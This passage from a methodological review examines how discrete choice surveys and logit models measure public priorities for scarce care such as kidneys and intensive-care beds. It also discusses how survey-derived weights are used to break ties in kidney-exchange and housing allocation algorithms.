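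These gains are probably larger than a real survey would achieve, because the simulated people reported their indecision accurately apart from some noise, and the program used the correct type of model for that indecision. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might say they were undecided to save effort. The fits in McElfresh and colleagues' study also suggest that people toss coins for different reasons, so a program built around the wrong reason could learn the wrong weights.

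### Good predictions from the wrong process

Someone who only wants to forecast choices could reply that a model need not describe how people think. Some of the best evidence for this reply comes from researchers who want to replace the linear logit. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-stage model in which a person first simplifies each attribute, for example by noting only whether a patient has any dependants, and then combines the simplified attributes to decide.

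Cousins and colleagues tested this on the choices from Boerstler and colleagues' experiments. In the two-stage model fitted to one participant's choices, having one dependant instead of none mattered much more than having two instead of one, and years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependants. An ordinary logistic model, which gives each attribute a constant weight, missed both patterns, but it predicted 76% of this person's choices correctly, compared with 78% for the two-stage model. Across all participants in the second study, the logistic model scored 89% and the two-stage model 90%. In the first study, both scored 90%.

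The researchers also simulated five decision-makers whose rules they knew. One gave a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to any patient with dependants and a point to any patient who had waited more than six years, then added random noise to the difference in points. The logistic model misrepresented how these decision-makers chose, but it still predicted 85% of their choices on average, compared with 89% for the two-stage model.

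This supports using the logit to forecast choices more than using it to set priorities. The simulated decision-maker gives no extra credit for waiting 12 years instead of seven, while a model with a constant weight gives those five years five times the credit of one. That mistake reduces accuracy only slightly over a random set of patients, but it could decide who gets a particular kidney. Accuracy on forced choices also doesn't measure whether people wanted to make them. A logit can correctly predict that people will choose a patient who has three drinks a week over one who has four. A rule based on that prediction would give the lighter drinker the kidney every time, even though most people would rather toss a coin.

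## Surveys: public preferences over who should get scarce care

Boerstler and colleagues asked each volunteer up to 600 questions about who should get a kidney. Few people would agree to answer that many, so researchers who want to know what a whole country thinks usually put between four and 30 questions to each of several hundred or several thousand people. They vary the patients by design so that they can use a model to estimate how much each criterion counts. This kind of survey is called a discrete choice experiment.

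### Building the survey

The first step is to choose the criteria. *Community Preferences for the Allocation & Donation of Organs* (Howard, Jan and colleagues, 2011) sets out the plan for PAraDOx, an Australian research programme on organ donation. Focus groups of 10 to 12 members of the public would discuss how to prioritise patients and then rank the factors that had come up. Each person's top factor would score 20 points, the next 19, and so on. In *Patient preferences for the allocation of deceased donor kidneys for transplantation* (Tong, Jan and colleagues, 2012), 37 Australian kidney patients identified and ranked criteria in a similar way. Other researchers start from existing guidelines. *Who Gets the Last Bed?* (Street, Street and Flynn, 2021) took its criteria for intensive-care beds from advice that the Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society had issued to doctors.

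Each criterion then needs levels, which are the values it can take. Street and colleagues gave age seven levels, occupation six, caring responsibilities five, earlier health five, and the chance of surviving with an intensive-care bed three (5%, 25% or 50%). These combine into 3,150 possible patients and almost five million possible pairs. Street and colleagues used a standard table of combinations, in which the levels of different criteria vary almost independently, to choose 98 pairs. They ruled out implausible patients, such as 25-year-olds with teenage children, and divided the pairs into seven sets of 14. Each respondent answered one set, so about 44 people judged each pair.

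The PAraDOx team planned an "efficient" design, which picks the pairs that should give the smallest standard errors. The best pairs depend on the weights, which nobody knows before the survey. The team therefore planned to try a first version on 100 people and use the weights estimated from their answers to design the final one.

Genie, Nicolò and Pasini, in *The role of heterogeneity of patients' preferences in kidney transplantation*, left out every pair in which one option was at least as good on every attribute. Such pairs provide no information about trade-offs, but leaving them out removes the clearest check for slips. van der Aa, Paulus and colleagues (2018), in *Varying Opinions on Who Deserves Collectively Financed Health Care Services*, kept one such pair in their Dutch survey. Of the 375 people who finished, 30 chose the worse option and were removed from the data. Someone who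 clicks at random has an even chance of choosing the better option, so if those 30 were clicking at random, about 30 more like them stayed in the data.

The last step is to fit the model, usually a mixed logit that holds each person's weights fixed. These surveys ask most questions only once, so researchers cannot use them to check whether a person's weights stay fixed, and the model will tend to count wavering as error.

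### Reading a mixed-logit table

A mixed-logit table gives two main numbers for each criterion, the mean weight and the standard deviation of the weight across people. If the mixing distribution is normal, the share of people with a positive weight is

Φ(mean / standard deviation)

where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of the number in brackets. A mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 give Φ(0.5), or 69%. So 69% of people count the criterion in a patient's favour and 31% count it against them. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.25, 98% would count it in the patient's favour.

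The weight on a category, such as an occupation, is relative to a reference category. The table below shows some of Street and colleagues' results, with shares calculated from the formula.

| Patient's characteristic | Compared with | Plain logit weight | Mixed logit mean | Standard deviation | Share of people on the majority side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of survival | 50% chance | −1.18 | −2.26 | 2.59 | 81% against |
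| Aged 85 | Aged 25 | −0.89 | −1.70 | 1.06 | 95% against |
| Parent of a child aged 5–12 | No dependants | 0.96 | 1.51 | 1.24 | 89% in favour |
| Frontline health worker | Unemployed before the pandemic | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 77% in favour |
| Retired | Unemployed before the pandemic | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.56 | 60% in favour |

Health workers and retired people have the same mean weight, but the standard deviation is much larger for retired people, which means respondents disagreed much more about them. Every patient aged 75 or 85 in the survey was retired, so it is difficult to separate respondents' views about retirement from their views about old age.

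The means and standard deviations are estimates, so each has a standard error. The standard deviation for health workers is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.29, which is only weak evidence that people disagree about how much priority to give them.

The weights are larger in the mixed logit than in the plain logit because of how the two models treat variation in answers. The mixed logit attributes part of it to differences in people's weights, which leaves less for the error term. Since λ is set to 1, less error appears as larger weights, so the increase doesn't mean that people cared more. The ratio between the weights on a 5% chance of survival and on being 85 is 1.33 in both models.

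### The last intensive-care bed

Street and colleagues surveyed 306 Australians in July 2020, while COVID-19 cases were rising in the state of Victoria. Respondents imagined they were lay members of a hospital's ethics committee. The hospital had one intensive-care bed left and two patients who needed it, and the patient who missed out would probably die.

In the plain logit, a better chance of survival, caring for children or an adult, and being under 65 clearly made respondents more likely to prioritize a patient. Occupation and earlier health had no clear effect. In the mixed logit, respondents modestly preferred frontline health workers and differed considerably in their preferences, especially in how much the chance of survival mattered to them.

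One of the 98 pairs shows how the two models differ. The first patient was a 25-year-old health worker who cared for an adult and had a 25% chance of survival. The second was 65 and unemployed, with a child under five and a 50% chance. The plain logit weights put the second patient ahead by only 0.035 points, which predicts an almost even split. The mixed logit also gives an average gap close to zero, but if the weights vary independently, the gap has a standard deviation of about 1.8 across respondents. About half of respondents would then favor one patient by at least 1.2 points and choose that patient at least 77% of the time.

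The latent class model shows who leans which way. It divides respondents into three groups:

- **Survival group (27%).** These people cared most about the chance of survival. They gave lower priority to patients aged 65 or over and slightly higher priority to carers.
- **Age group (41%).** These people cared about survival too, but they marked patients down from the age of 45. They slightly favoured carers and frontline health workers.
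- **Third group (32%).** Few of this group's weights differed clearly from zero, and it slightly preferred patients with a 5% chance of survival to those with a better one.

In the survival group, 9 of the 11 people who saw the pair chose the 65-year-old. In the age group, 13 of 17 chose the 25-year-old. The contrast is partly circular, because the model used these same answers to sort people into groups.

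Street and colleagues preferred this model because it had the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls as fit improves and rises with each extra parameter. It scored 5,096, compared with 5,344 for a mixed logit with uncorrelated weights and 5,603 for one with correlated weights. Letting 21 weights correlate adds 210 parameters, so the last model's penalty was large. The BIC suggests that three groups summarise the answers well, but it doesn't prove that Australians actually divide into three groups.

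The third group matters most for the question of error because its answers look random. After every choice, respondents said whether tossing a coin would have been fairer. The third group said yes for 57% of its pairs, compared with 21% for the survival group and 29% for the age group. Some people in the third group may have objected to choosing between patients. But when later asked how hospitals should allocate beds, only three of the 78 people in this group who answered wanted random selection, and 41 wanted a senior doctor or official rules to decide.

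The third group took about as long over the survey as everyone else, so there is no sign that they rushed. Street and colleagues suggest that some misunderstood the survival score or found it hard to engage with imaginary patients. Each person may also have followed a consistent rule, with the different rules cancelling out in the group's average. Repeating some of the questions would have helped separate these explanations.

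People favoured a coin toss for 35% of the pairs in which both patients had the same chance of survival, and for 36% of the other pairs. Street and colleagues had expected them to favour it more often when the chances were equal. The result fits the earlier finding that many people who choose a coin toss lean towards one patient but would rather not act on that leaning.

### Donated organs

*Community preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation* (Howard, Jan and colleagues, 2015) reports the PAraDOx survey on allocation. In the survey, 2,051 Australians each made 30 choices between two patients, and the researchers fitted a mixed logit to the responses. Respondents favoured younger patients, carers, people who had waited longer and people whose relatives had registered as donors. Every criterion except sex and diabetes clearly affected choices.

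Respondents gave need more weight than benefit. A patient who would live a year longer than another without a transplant had to gain 1.49 more years of life expectancy after the transplant to have an equal claim. With a three-year difference, the patient had to gain about four and a half more years. Howard and colleagues conclude that rules favouring the patients who would survive longest may not match what the community wants.

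This seems to contradict the intensive-care study, in which the chance of survival was one of the strongest criteria. But Street and colleagues told respondents that both patients would probably die without the bed, so the patients' need was about the same and respondents could not have put need first.

Genie and colleagues asked 248 patients waiting for a kidney at the transplant centre in Padua to each choose 16 times between two possible transplants for themselves. The transplants differed in waiting time, how long the kidney would last, and the risks of infection and cancer. The answers show which transplants these patients prefer, but not which patients they think should get a kidney first.

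The researchers express the results as willingness to wait, the number of extra months a patient would accept for a better kidney. This is a ratio of weights, so λ cancels out. Many analysts give everyone the same weight on waiting time, which makes the ratio easy to calculate but makes differences in sensitivity look like differences in willingness to wait. Genie and colleagues avoided this by letting the weight on time vary between people and modelling willingness to wait directly as normally distributed. The last column below is calculated from that distribution.

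| Improvement in the kidney | Mean willingness to wait (months) | Standard deviation | Share with a negative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts one more year | 7.5 | 5.4 | 8% |
| Standard instead of raised infection risk | 31.5 | 26.8 | 12% |
| Standard instead of raised cancer risk | 34.6 | 26.5 | 10% |

Taken literally, the estimates imply that 8% of patients would wait longer for a kidney that fails sooner. Genie and colleagues recognise that this result comes from using a normal distribution, which allows willingness to wait to be negative. A log-normal distribution removed the negative values but implied that some patients would accept unreasonably long waits.

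Some of the variation is systematic. Among patients with an average time on dialysis, a 20-year-old would wait about ten and a half months for each extra year of kidney function, while a 75-year-old would wait only five. Genie and colleagues note that patients' preferences may therefore change as they age on the waiting list, though testing this would require asking the same patients again later. They also found that an option's position on the page affected choices, which is clearly error because position has no bearing on the transplant itself.

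They then simulated a year of 260 transplants under two rules. One gave each kidney to the compatible patient who had been on dialysis longest, and the other gave it to the compatible patient with the highest estimated utility from it. The second rule produced more utility, mostly in the first 75 transplants, as expected of a rule that selects patients by utility. Comparing utilities between patients is also doubtful, because a patient's estimated utility depends partly on how consistently they answered. Under the second rule, two patients with the same willingness to wait could get different priority just because one answered more consistently.

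### Germany and the Netherlands

Diederich, Swait and Wirsik (2012), in *Citizen Participation in Patient Prioritization Policy Decisions*, first asked 2,031 Germans whether it was justifiable to treat certain groups before everyone else. Each person then saw four sets of three patients and said whom to treat first and whom to treat last. This ranks all three patients in a set, which counts as two choices in a logit model, the best of three and then the better of the remaining two.

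Diederich and colleagues compared criteria by relative importance, which is the difference between the weights on a criterion's best and worst levels, divided by the sum of these differences across all criteria. Severity of disease scored 50%, quality of life 25%, age 12% and an unhealthy lifestyle 0.8%. Their plain logit cannot show whether people ignored lifestyle or were evenly split over it. But when asked directly, 89% rejected priority for people with healthy lifestyles, which makes the first explanation more likely.

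In the Dutch survey by van der Aa and colleagues, respondents chose which of two people more deserved care paid for by everyone. Lifestyle scored 19%. A less than ideal lifestyle had a mean weight of −1.04 and a standard deviation of 0.60, which implies that 96% of people counted it against a patient. To offset it, a patient had to stand to lose about 26 more percentage points of quality of life without treatment.

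The wording of the questions probably explains part of the difference, though the Dutch may also be stricter than the Germans. "Who deserves this?" invites blame more than "Whom would you treat first?" does. Diederich and colleagues' respondents were quite willing to hold people responsible in another context, where 68% supported extra charges for smokers and 76% for users of drugs such as heroin. The researchers suggest that the examples made a difference and that charging someone is milder than making them wait.

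The Dutch survey also left out how well treatment would work. Respondents might have given smokers lower priority because they expected treatment to help them less, and van der Aa and colleagues acknowledge that lifestyle can affect judgements in this way. Howard and colleagues' survey did give each patient's expected survival, and lifestyle still influenced choices, so expected results probably don't fully explain the effect of lifestyle.

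In a newer Dutch study, *OP05 Societal Preferences For Prioritizing Patients Suffering From Breast Cancer*, Reckers-Droog, van Alphen and colleagues (2025) asked 1,046 people to prioritise patients with breast cancer, deafness or a worn knee joint for scarce operations. Respondents put breast cancer first, and favoured patients who were worse off before surgery, who would gain more from it or who had waited longer. They gave older patients lower priority, except among deaf patients, where older patients got higher priority. A model with a single age weight for all conditions could not represent this difference.

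Reckers-Droog and colleagues found that people differed mostly in how strong their preferences were, and less in which patients they favoured, which is encouraging for anyone looking for common ground. However, Hess and Rose's argument applies here too, so some of the apparent difference in strength may be noise.

Health professionals and policy makers may have different priorities from the public. *Priority setting in the German healthcare system* (Meusel, Mentzakis and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 263 German policy makers, researchers and health professionals, who made 16 choices between health programmes. Severity had the largest mean weight, 1.17, with a standard deviation of 1.19, so about 84% favoured programmes for severe disease. Programmes for people over 60 had a mean weight of −0.83 relative to programmes for children. The standard deviation is printed as −0.57, but its sign has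 no meaning, and the same calculation implies that 93% favoured programmes for children over those for people over 60.

Meusel and colleagues conclude that these decision makers prefer efficiency to equity, but this conclusion depends on how the researchers grouped the criteria. They added together three popular efficiency criteria (cost-effectiveness, the number of people helped and the benefit to each) and compared the total with severity, age and public subsidy. Of those last three, only severity had a clearly positive weight. If the researchers had compared one efficiency criterion with severity alone, equity would have come out ahead.

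### Thirteen criteria in Iran

Darvishi, Akbari Sari and colleagues (2025), in *Developing the Iranian health insurance benefit optimization model*, asked about the criteria directly rather than about patients. They showed 163 Iranian health experts 13 lists of four criteria, such as safety, disease severity and effect on the budget. The experts picked the most and least important criterion on each list. Every criterion appeared on four lists.

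In the mixed logit, each criterion's odds ratio relative to safety is e raised to the power of its mean weight. Cost-effectiveness had the highest ratio, 5.58, and ease of use the lowest, 0.19. Darvishi and colleagues rescaled the ratios to add up to 100%, which gave cost-effectiveness 30.5% and ease of use 1%. They used these percentages to score 13 treatments and other technologies, and the ranking differed considerably from one based on cost-effectiveness alone.

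The rescaling's weakness is that it exponentiates the weights, which makes their ratios depend on λ. If the experts had held the same views but answered twice as consistently, every mean weight would have doubled. The odds ratio for cost-effectiveness would have risen from 5.58 to about 31, and its ratio to the one for ease of use from about 29 to more than 800. The 30.5% therefore partly measures how consistently the experts answered, and an insurer that used it would be treating that consistency as a value judgement.

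Asking about criteria without levels also leaves out the trade-offs. An expert can call both severity and cost important without revealing how much extra cost a more severe disease would justify.

### Where the studies agree

| Study | Older patients | Expected benefit | Unhealthy lifestyle | Social role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street and colleagues (intensive care) | Lower priority | Very important | Not included | Carers favoured; occupation minor |
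| Howard and colleagues (organs, 2015) | Lower priority | Important, but less than need | Affected choices | Carers favoured |
| Diederich and colleagues (general care) | Slightly lower priority | Not included | Almost no effect | Small effects |
| van der Aa and colleagues (general care) | Not included | Not included | Lower priority | Not included |
| Reckers-Droog and colleagues (surgery) | Lower priority, except for deafness | Important | Not included | Not included |
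| Meusel and colleagues (programmes) | Lower priority | Important | Not included | Not included |

The studies mostly agree on which factors raise or lower a patient's priority. Expected benefit counted in a patient's favour wherever researchers included it, and so did caring for others. Older patients usually got lower priority, but the size of the effect varied widely. In the plain logit for intensive care, being 85 instead of 25 mattered about three quarters as much as having a 5% instead of a 50% chance of survival. In the German survey, being 87 instead of 25 mattered only a fifth as much as having a mild instead of a severe disease.

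The method affects the result for age even within one sample. When Diederich and colleagues asked directly, 73% of German respondents supported priority for children, 50% for senior citizens and 14% for people of working age. In the choice experiment, the same respondents slightly favoured a 43-year-old over patients of 25, 68 or 87. The experiment included no children, so it could not measure the preference for them, which was the strongest age preference in the direct questions.

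### Objections to the answers

The importance of a criterion in these surveys depends on the levels the researchers chose. van der Aa and colleagues varied the loss of quality of life from 20% to 60%, which gave medical need an importance of about 30%. If the range had started at 5% and people had used the same weights, the figure would have been about 36%. The researchers accept this and treat importance only as a guide. Exchange rates such as Howard and colleagues' 1.49 years are safer, because they don't depend on the range in this way as long as each year counts the same.

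Omitted criteria are harder to deal with. Street and colleagues left out social deprivation because they saw no way to describe it without mentioning things like race or wealth, although the guidelines they were testing allowed doctors to consider it. van der Aa and colleagues left out age and ethnicity. If respondents guess at what is missing, the weights on the other criteria will reflect their guesses. Researchers can fill some of the gaps with new surveys. For example, *What Value Do Dutch Citizens Place on Health Interventions* (Meulman, Rotteveel and colleagues, 2026) reports a choice experiment on programmes that bring larger health gains to people on lower incomes.

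People may also read the same question differently. When Australians interviewed for *A qualitative study to understand public views on the relative value* chose between health gains for children and for adults, their choices depended largely on what they thought the gain would mean for each age group, including how well a child or an adult would cope with an illness. Two people with the same values could therefore choose differently because they imagined different lives, and this would appear in a model as a difference in weights. In *Understanding citizens' preferences for prioritising patients*, Reindersma, van Alphen and Reckers-Droog (2026) had Dutch citizens think aloud about priorities for surgery, which can reveal such assumptions.

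People's preferences can also depend on their role in the question. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, had people choose one drink for two guests whose enjoyment of each drink was known. Most choices were consistent with making the less happy guest as happy as possible. When participants learned that they were players themselves, they moved towards maximising the guests' total happiness. Wickramasekera, Ta and colleagues (2025), in *Using Discrete Choice Experiments (DCEs) to Compare Social and Personal Preferences*, were the first to compare personal and social preferences for health using otherwise identical questions, so it is risky to assume that Genie and colleagues' patients would make the same trade-offs for other people.

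Framing does not always change the result. In a UK experiment, *The Moral Justifications of Disability Discrimination in Health Care Allocation*, most respondents opposed giving disabled people lower priority for cataract surgery on grounds of cost-effectiveness. Varying the reason given for the lower priority made no significant difference.

Asking about several allocation methods in one survey can also influence the answers. Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Lottery or Triage?* by asking each of 15,380 people in 14 countries to judge only one method. In the scenario, a hospital had 500 COVID-19 vaccines for 1,000 nurses and would allocate them either by lottery or by a committee of expert doctors. Average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 was 37 for the lottery and 61 for the committee, and the committee scored higher in every country. Thomas and colleagues also describe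 an earlier experiment in which most Dutch students said that two patients deserved a hospital bed equally, but only 17% used a coin to decide. Forced choices between patients would not have revealed that these students saw the two as equal.

All the choices in these surveys are hypothetical, and people might decide differently if a real patient were going to die. Genie and colleagues reduced the problem by surveying people who were waiting for a kidney and by using the words that surgeons use with patients. Testing whether survey answers predict real decisions requires records of those decisions. Such records hardly exist for members of the public, because the public almost never allocates organs or beds.

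### From preferences to policy

Even perfectly measured preferences might be a poor basis for policy, but defenders of the surveys give several reasons for using those preferences. Elalouf, Pliskin and Kogut (2020), in *Attitudes, knowledge, and preferences of the Israeli public*, point out that the supply of organs depends on the public's willingness to donate, yet allocation rules don't explicitly consider the public's priorities. Diederich and colleagues argue that governments, doctors and drug companies already make their wishes known, while patients struggle to be heard. Reckers-Droog and colleagues suggest that decisions may gain legitimacy if they match what society wants.

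These are good reasons to consult the public, but they don't show that a majority's preferences should decide. Researchers already accept limits on the public's say. Van der Aa and colleagues left out ethnicity and other aspects of identity because discrimination law forbids using them, a reason that would hold no matter how many people wanted them used. They also note that expressing a preference in a survey is different from wanting it to become policy.

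An average can also hide the preferences of the people a rule affects most. A British study co-written by the kidney specialist Robert Higgins found that South Asian and other ethnic-minority patients had different priorities for transplants. These groups are more prone to kidney disease and have lower rates of organ donation, so they lose out when tissue matching decides who gets a kidney. In a representative sample of the whole population, their answers would barely change the mean weights.

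Defenders could reply that somebody has to set the weights, and that doctors and officials have biases too. The public is also not always hostile to minorities, as the UK experiment on disability shows. A mixed logit or latent class model can at least show disagreement, which a single committee decision may not.

Street and colleagues go further and say that decision makers would reflect community values if they used caring responsibilities to choose between patients. Both groups with clear priorities support this, but they disagree about how much age should count, and the larger group contains only 41% of respondents. Average weights would be a compromise that neither group holds, and would also include the answers of the one-third of respondents who may have had no settled view.

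## Surveys used to set priorities in allocation algorithms

An algorithm that allocates organs has to select a recipient even when the people surveyed disagree about who should have priority, so its designers must turn that disagreement into a rule. Researchers have worked through this step in most detail for kidney exchanges.

A kidney exchange serves patients who have a willing donor whose kidney doesn't suit them. Two pairs can trade if each patient's donor suits the other patient. Cycles of three or four pairs also work, but surgeons must do all the transplants in a cycle at the same time, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. Several countries use algorithms to choose the trades. In the US exchange, a committee decides how much weight each possible transplant gets.

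Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried using the public's survey answers to score patients, but used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of patients it can match. Among the sets of trades that match that many, it then picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. If one patient-donor pair could trade with either of two others, two patients would get kidneys either way, and the scores would decide which two. If another set of trades matched three patients, the algorithm would choose it regardless of their scores. Freedman and colleagues set this limit because they never asked survey respondents to weigh two patients against three.

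### Eight patients and 28 questions

To choose the criteria, the researchers asked 100 people recruited online to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. People listed age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, although the question had used age as its example. Health behaviour, such as diet and drug use, came next (53 to 5), followed by general health (44 to 9) and dependants (18 to 5). The researchers kept only the first three. An open question measures what comes to mind, which may differ from what people care about when prompted. In the Australian surveys, caring for others counted in a patient's favour, but it is not one of this algorithm's criteria.

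A new group of 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Everyone judged all 28 possible pairs, and the researchers fitted one Bradley–Terry model to the 8,092 answers.

| Patient | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
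| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

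The scores are Luce's scale values, so the model gives the first patient a 1/(1 + 0.236) = 81% chance of beating the second.

If youth, light drinking and good health all count in a patient's favour, the first patient dominates the other seven. Participants chose somebody else 6% of the time. In Boerstler and colleagues' kidney experiments, people chose the dominated patient in at most 0.5% of their answers. Some of the 6% are probably slips by people who were paid a dollar for the whole survey. Others may come from people who think a patient's age or drinking should not count, but had to pick someone. The survey asked each question once, so there are no repeated answers to help tell these explanations apart. Circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, would have given some indication, because a person with fixed weights who makes no errors never makes them.

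Since everyone compared every pair, the Bradley–Terry scores rank the patients in the same order as a count of wins. The model adds only the gaps between scores, which depend on λ. If the participants had held the same values but answered twice as consistently, each score would have been the square of its current value, and the second patient's would have been 0.056 instead of 0.236.

When Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), the algorithm matched almost the same proportion of each type of patient. The size of the gaps between scores could still change a particular decision. With the original scores, saving the first and last patients in the table has a higher total (1.003) than saving two patients like the second (0.472). With the evenly spaced scores, saving the two patients like the second has the higher total, by 1.998 to 1.993.

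In 20 simulations of five years each, the algorithm matched about 61.7% of pairs with or without the scores. With the scores, it matched the most popular type of patient nearly twice as often as the least popular. Almost all of this effect fell on pairs in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB, so tie-breaking can largely determine which of these patients get a transplant. These pairs are the hardest to match because type O patients can take only type O kidneys, and only type AB patients can take kidneys from type AB donors.

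Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. The participants were not a representative sample, and few would have known the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. The researchers would want a survey to include patients, donors and surgeons, and to use more than two possible ages.

### New weights for every pair

With a single set of scores, a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks wins every tie, although some participants chose otherwise. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, therefore fitted a mixed logit to the same answers. It is a random-coefficients logit with a normal mixing distribution, which economists know from studies of consumer demand as the Berry–Levinsohn–Pakes model. Each patient has three features, x, which record whether the patient is 30, rarely drinks and is otherwise healthy.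 The likelihood of person k's answers is

L_k(μ, Σ) = E [ ∏ exp(β·x_chosen) / (exp(β·x_i) + exp(β·x_j)) ]

The product runs over the 28 pairs, and x_chosen describes the patient the person picked from each pair. E is the average over weights β drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variances and covariances of the weights. Freedman estimated μ and Σ by maximum likelihood. The product is inside the average, so the model assumes that each person kept the same weights throughout the survey.

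Whenever a new patient and donor join the exchange, the algorithm draws a set of weights from this distribution. It uses them to score every patient who could receive that donor's kidney, then rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. The weights represent the views of the surveyed population, not the donor's. As before, the scores only break ties between solutions that match the most patients.

Freedman compared three versions of the algorithm, running 50 five-year simulations of each. For every transplant, the simulation recorded the rank of the recipient's profile, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst), under the weights drawn for that donor.

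| Version | How it breaks ties | Median average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | At random | 4.06 |
| Homogeneous | One set of Bradley–Terry scores for everybody | 3.66 |
| Heterogeneous | New weights for each pair that joins | 3.24 |

All three versions matched about 62% of patients, so the better ranks did not reduce the number of transplants. The single set of scores produced about half of the total improvement.

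The measure favours the heterogeneous version because it scores each transplant with the same weights the algorithm used to choose it. Suppose 70% of people would give a kidney to Patient A and 30% to Patient B. An algorithm that follows the preference of one randomly drawn person will always satisfy that person, but a second randomly drawn person will agree with the result only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The second person would agree 70% of the time if the algorithm always chose Patient A.

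More generally, when an independent person does the judging, random draws cannot achieve a better average rank than always favouring the patient with the best average rank. Freedman's result shows that the algorithm follows its draws well, but not that it would satisfy more people. A fairer test would fit the model to some respondents and let the others rank the transplants.

### What random draws mean for patients

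Fairness is a better argument for drawing weights at random. Always choosing Patient A gives the 30% who disagree no influence and Patient B no chance. Random draws give each view influence in proportion to the number of people who hold it, as in the voting rule called random dictatorship. In Freedman's simulations, popular types of patient still did better than unpopular ones, but the differences were smaller than with a single set of scores.

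The appeal of this approach depends on why the weights vary. If people firmly disagree, sharing influence among them is a reasonable compromise, but if the variation comes from mistakes, the algorithm gives some kidneys to patients whom nobody meant to favour. Freedman's version is vulnerable to this because a normal distribution allows weights with the wrong sign, so some draws will rank a 70-year-old heavy drinker with a history of cancer above a healthy 30-year-old. Freedman treats choices against the healthy 30-year-old as differences in values, but some of them were probably mistakes.

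The formula for the score raises a similar problem. For a donor u and a possible recipient v it is

score = β_u·x_v + ε_uv

The last term, ε, is a newly drawn random error, like the one in the model of the survey answers. When the algorithm adds it to a priority score, two patients with identical records can get different priority, and the difference doesn't reflect any respondent's views. A log-normal mixing distribution and a score without ε would avoid both problems while still giving minority views some influence.

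If people's weights are unsettled, choosing by a random draw from the fitted distribution reproduces their indecision, which may not be what they want. Many participants in McElfresh and colleagues' experiment preferred a coin toss, which gives both patients an equal chance. A draw from the fitted distribution still favours whichever patient most people lean towards.

Random draws also make decisions harder to explain to the patient who loses out. The exchange could truthfully say only that somebody else ranked higher under the weights drawn that day. A single draw matters little for most patients, because unmatched patients stay in the pool and there is a new draw for each donor. But the patients who are hardest to match have few suitable donors, so they get fewer draws, and the way the algorithm breaks ties affects them most.

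### Letting models vote

Another approach keeps each person's preferences separate until a decision is needed. WeBuildAI, a system that Min Kyung Lee and colleagues developed for distributing food donations, builds a model of each participant's views and uses each model to rank the possible recipients of a donation. It then combines the rankings with the Borda count, which gives a recipient more points for a higher rank. Freedman groups WeBuildAI with methods that produce a single representative decision, which may be far from what many individuals want.

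The first kidney study's method was close to a Borda count, because if a respondent's 28 answers form a consistent ranking, the number of comparisons a patient wins equals the Borda points the respondent would award that patient. Modelling each respondent first has the practical advantage that the models can vote on new cases. It also reduces the effect of slips, since one odd answer barely changes a respondent's estimated weights. However, if a respondent wavers between two priorities, fitting a model smooths that out too, and the model will consistently vote for an average that the respondent may never have held.

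### Preparing for the worst case

Mixed logits and voting models estimate what people want. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) instead keeps every set of weights consistent with the answers, without estimating which is most likely. Its main example is housing in Los Angeles, where more than 66,000 people were homeless on any given night and only 22,769 housing units had become available over the previous year. Officials compare allocation policies, typically about ten times, and the method then recommends one.

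Suppose an official prefers policy 1 to policy 2 in question k. With u for the weights and x₁ and x₂ for the attributes of the policies, the answer adds the condition

u·(x₁ − x₂) > −ε_k

Here ε_k is an allowance for inconsistency rather than a random draw, and the allowances for all the questions can total at most a fixed budget, Γ. This permits mistakes when two policies are nearly equal in value but rules out large mistakes.

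For example, let w be the weight on efficiency and 1 − w the weight on equity. An efficient policy scores 10 on efficiency and 0 on equity, an equitable policy scores the reverse, and a compromise scores 4.5 on both. An official who prefers the equitable policy to the efficient one should have a w below 0.5. With an allowance of two points, w could be as high as 0.6. Suppose earlier answers have ruled out values of w below 0.3.

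| Policy | Utility when w = 0.3 | Utility when w = 0.6 | Lowest utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Equitable | 7 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Compromise | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

Regret is the utility lost by not choosing the policy that turns out to be best. An analyst who wants to maximise the lowest possible utility would recommend the compromise, and one who wants to minimise the largest possible regret would recommend the equitable policy. Vayanos and colleagues develop the method for both rules and find that the best questions to ask depend on the rule used.

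In *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery*, Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu (2020) apply the worst-case approach to recommending kidney allocation policies to the officials who oversee US transplants.

This method is appealing for one official with unsettled weights, because the recommended policy is tolerable whichever weights the official favors that day. It suits a divided public less well. A set of possible weights doesn't show how many people hold each view, so one person with extreme weights could change the recommendation for everyone. The method also doesn't avoid probability completely, because the analyst has to choose a value for Γ, and Vayanos and colleagues suggest calculating it from an assumed normal distribution of errors.

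### Comparing attributes to allocate lungs

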